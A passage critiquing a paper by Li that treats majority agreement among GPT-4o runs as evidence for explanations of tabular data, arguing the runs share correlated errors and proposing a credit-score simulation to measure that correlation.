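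The weak point is the assumption that the runs are independent. In Li's main experiments, every run used GPT-4o, learned from the same data, and started from a paraphrase of the same prompt. Li adds some variation by hiding a random 20% of the table's columns at each step, which may expose claims that depend on a single column. But hiding columns can't remove a GPT-4o bias that affects every run, or a coincidence that appears throughout the data. If GPT-4o tends to describe older customers as loyal, that claim may appear in most runs.

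Li also assumes that a badly wrong explanation cannot produce nearly the best possible predictions by accident. The corresponding assumption fails for autoencoders, where almost entirely implausible descriptions led to reconstructions of nearly the same quality. A majority of accurate reconstructions would therefore not be good evidence that the shared claims are true.

Li reports that the majority explanation becomes stable as more runs are added. This would happen whether the runs were independent or shared the same errors. A simulation in the same paper could help distinguish the two cases, because it generates credit scores from a known formula in which each additional credit inquiry lowers the score by the same amount. An explanation in which inquiries stop mattering after the fifth would therefore be false. Counting how often pairs of runs produce the same false claim would directly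 measure how correlated their errors are.
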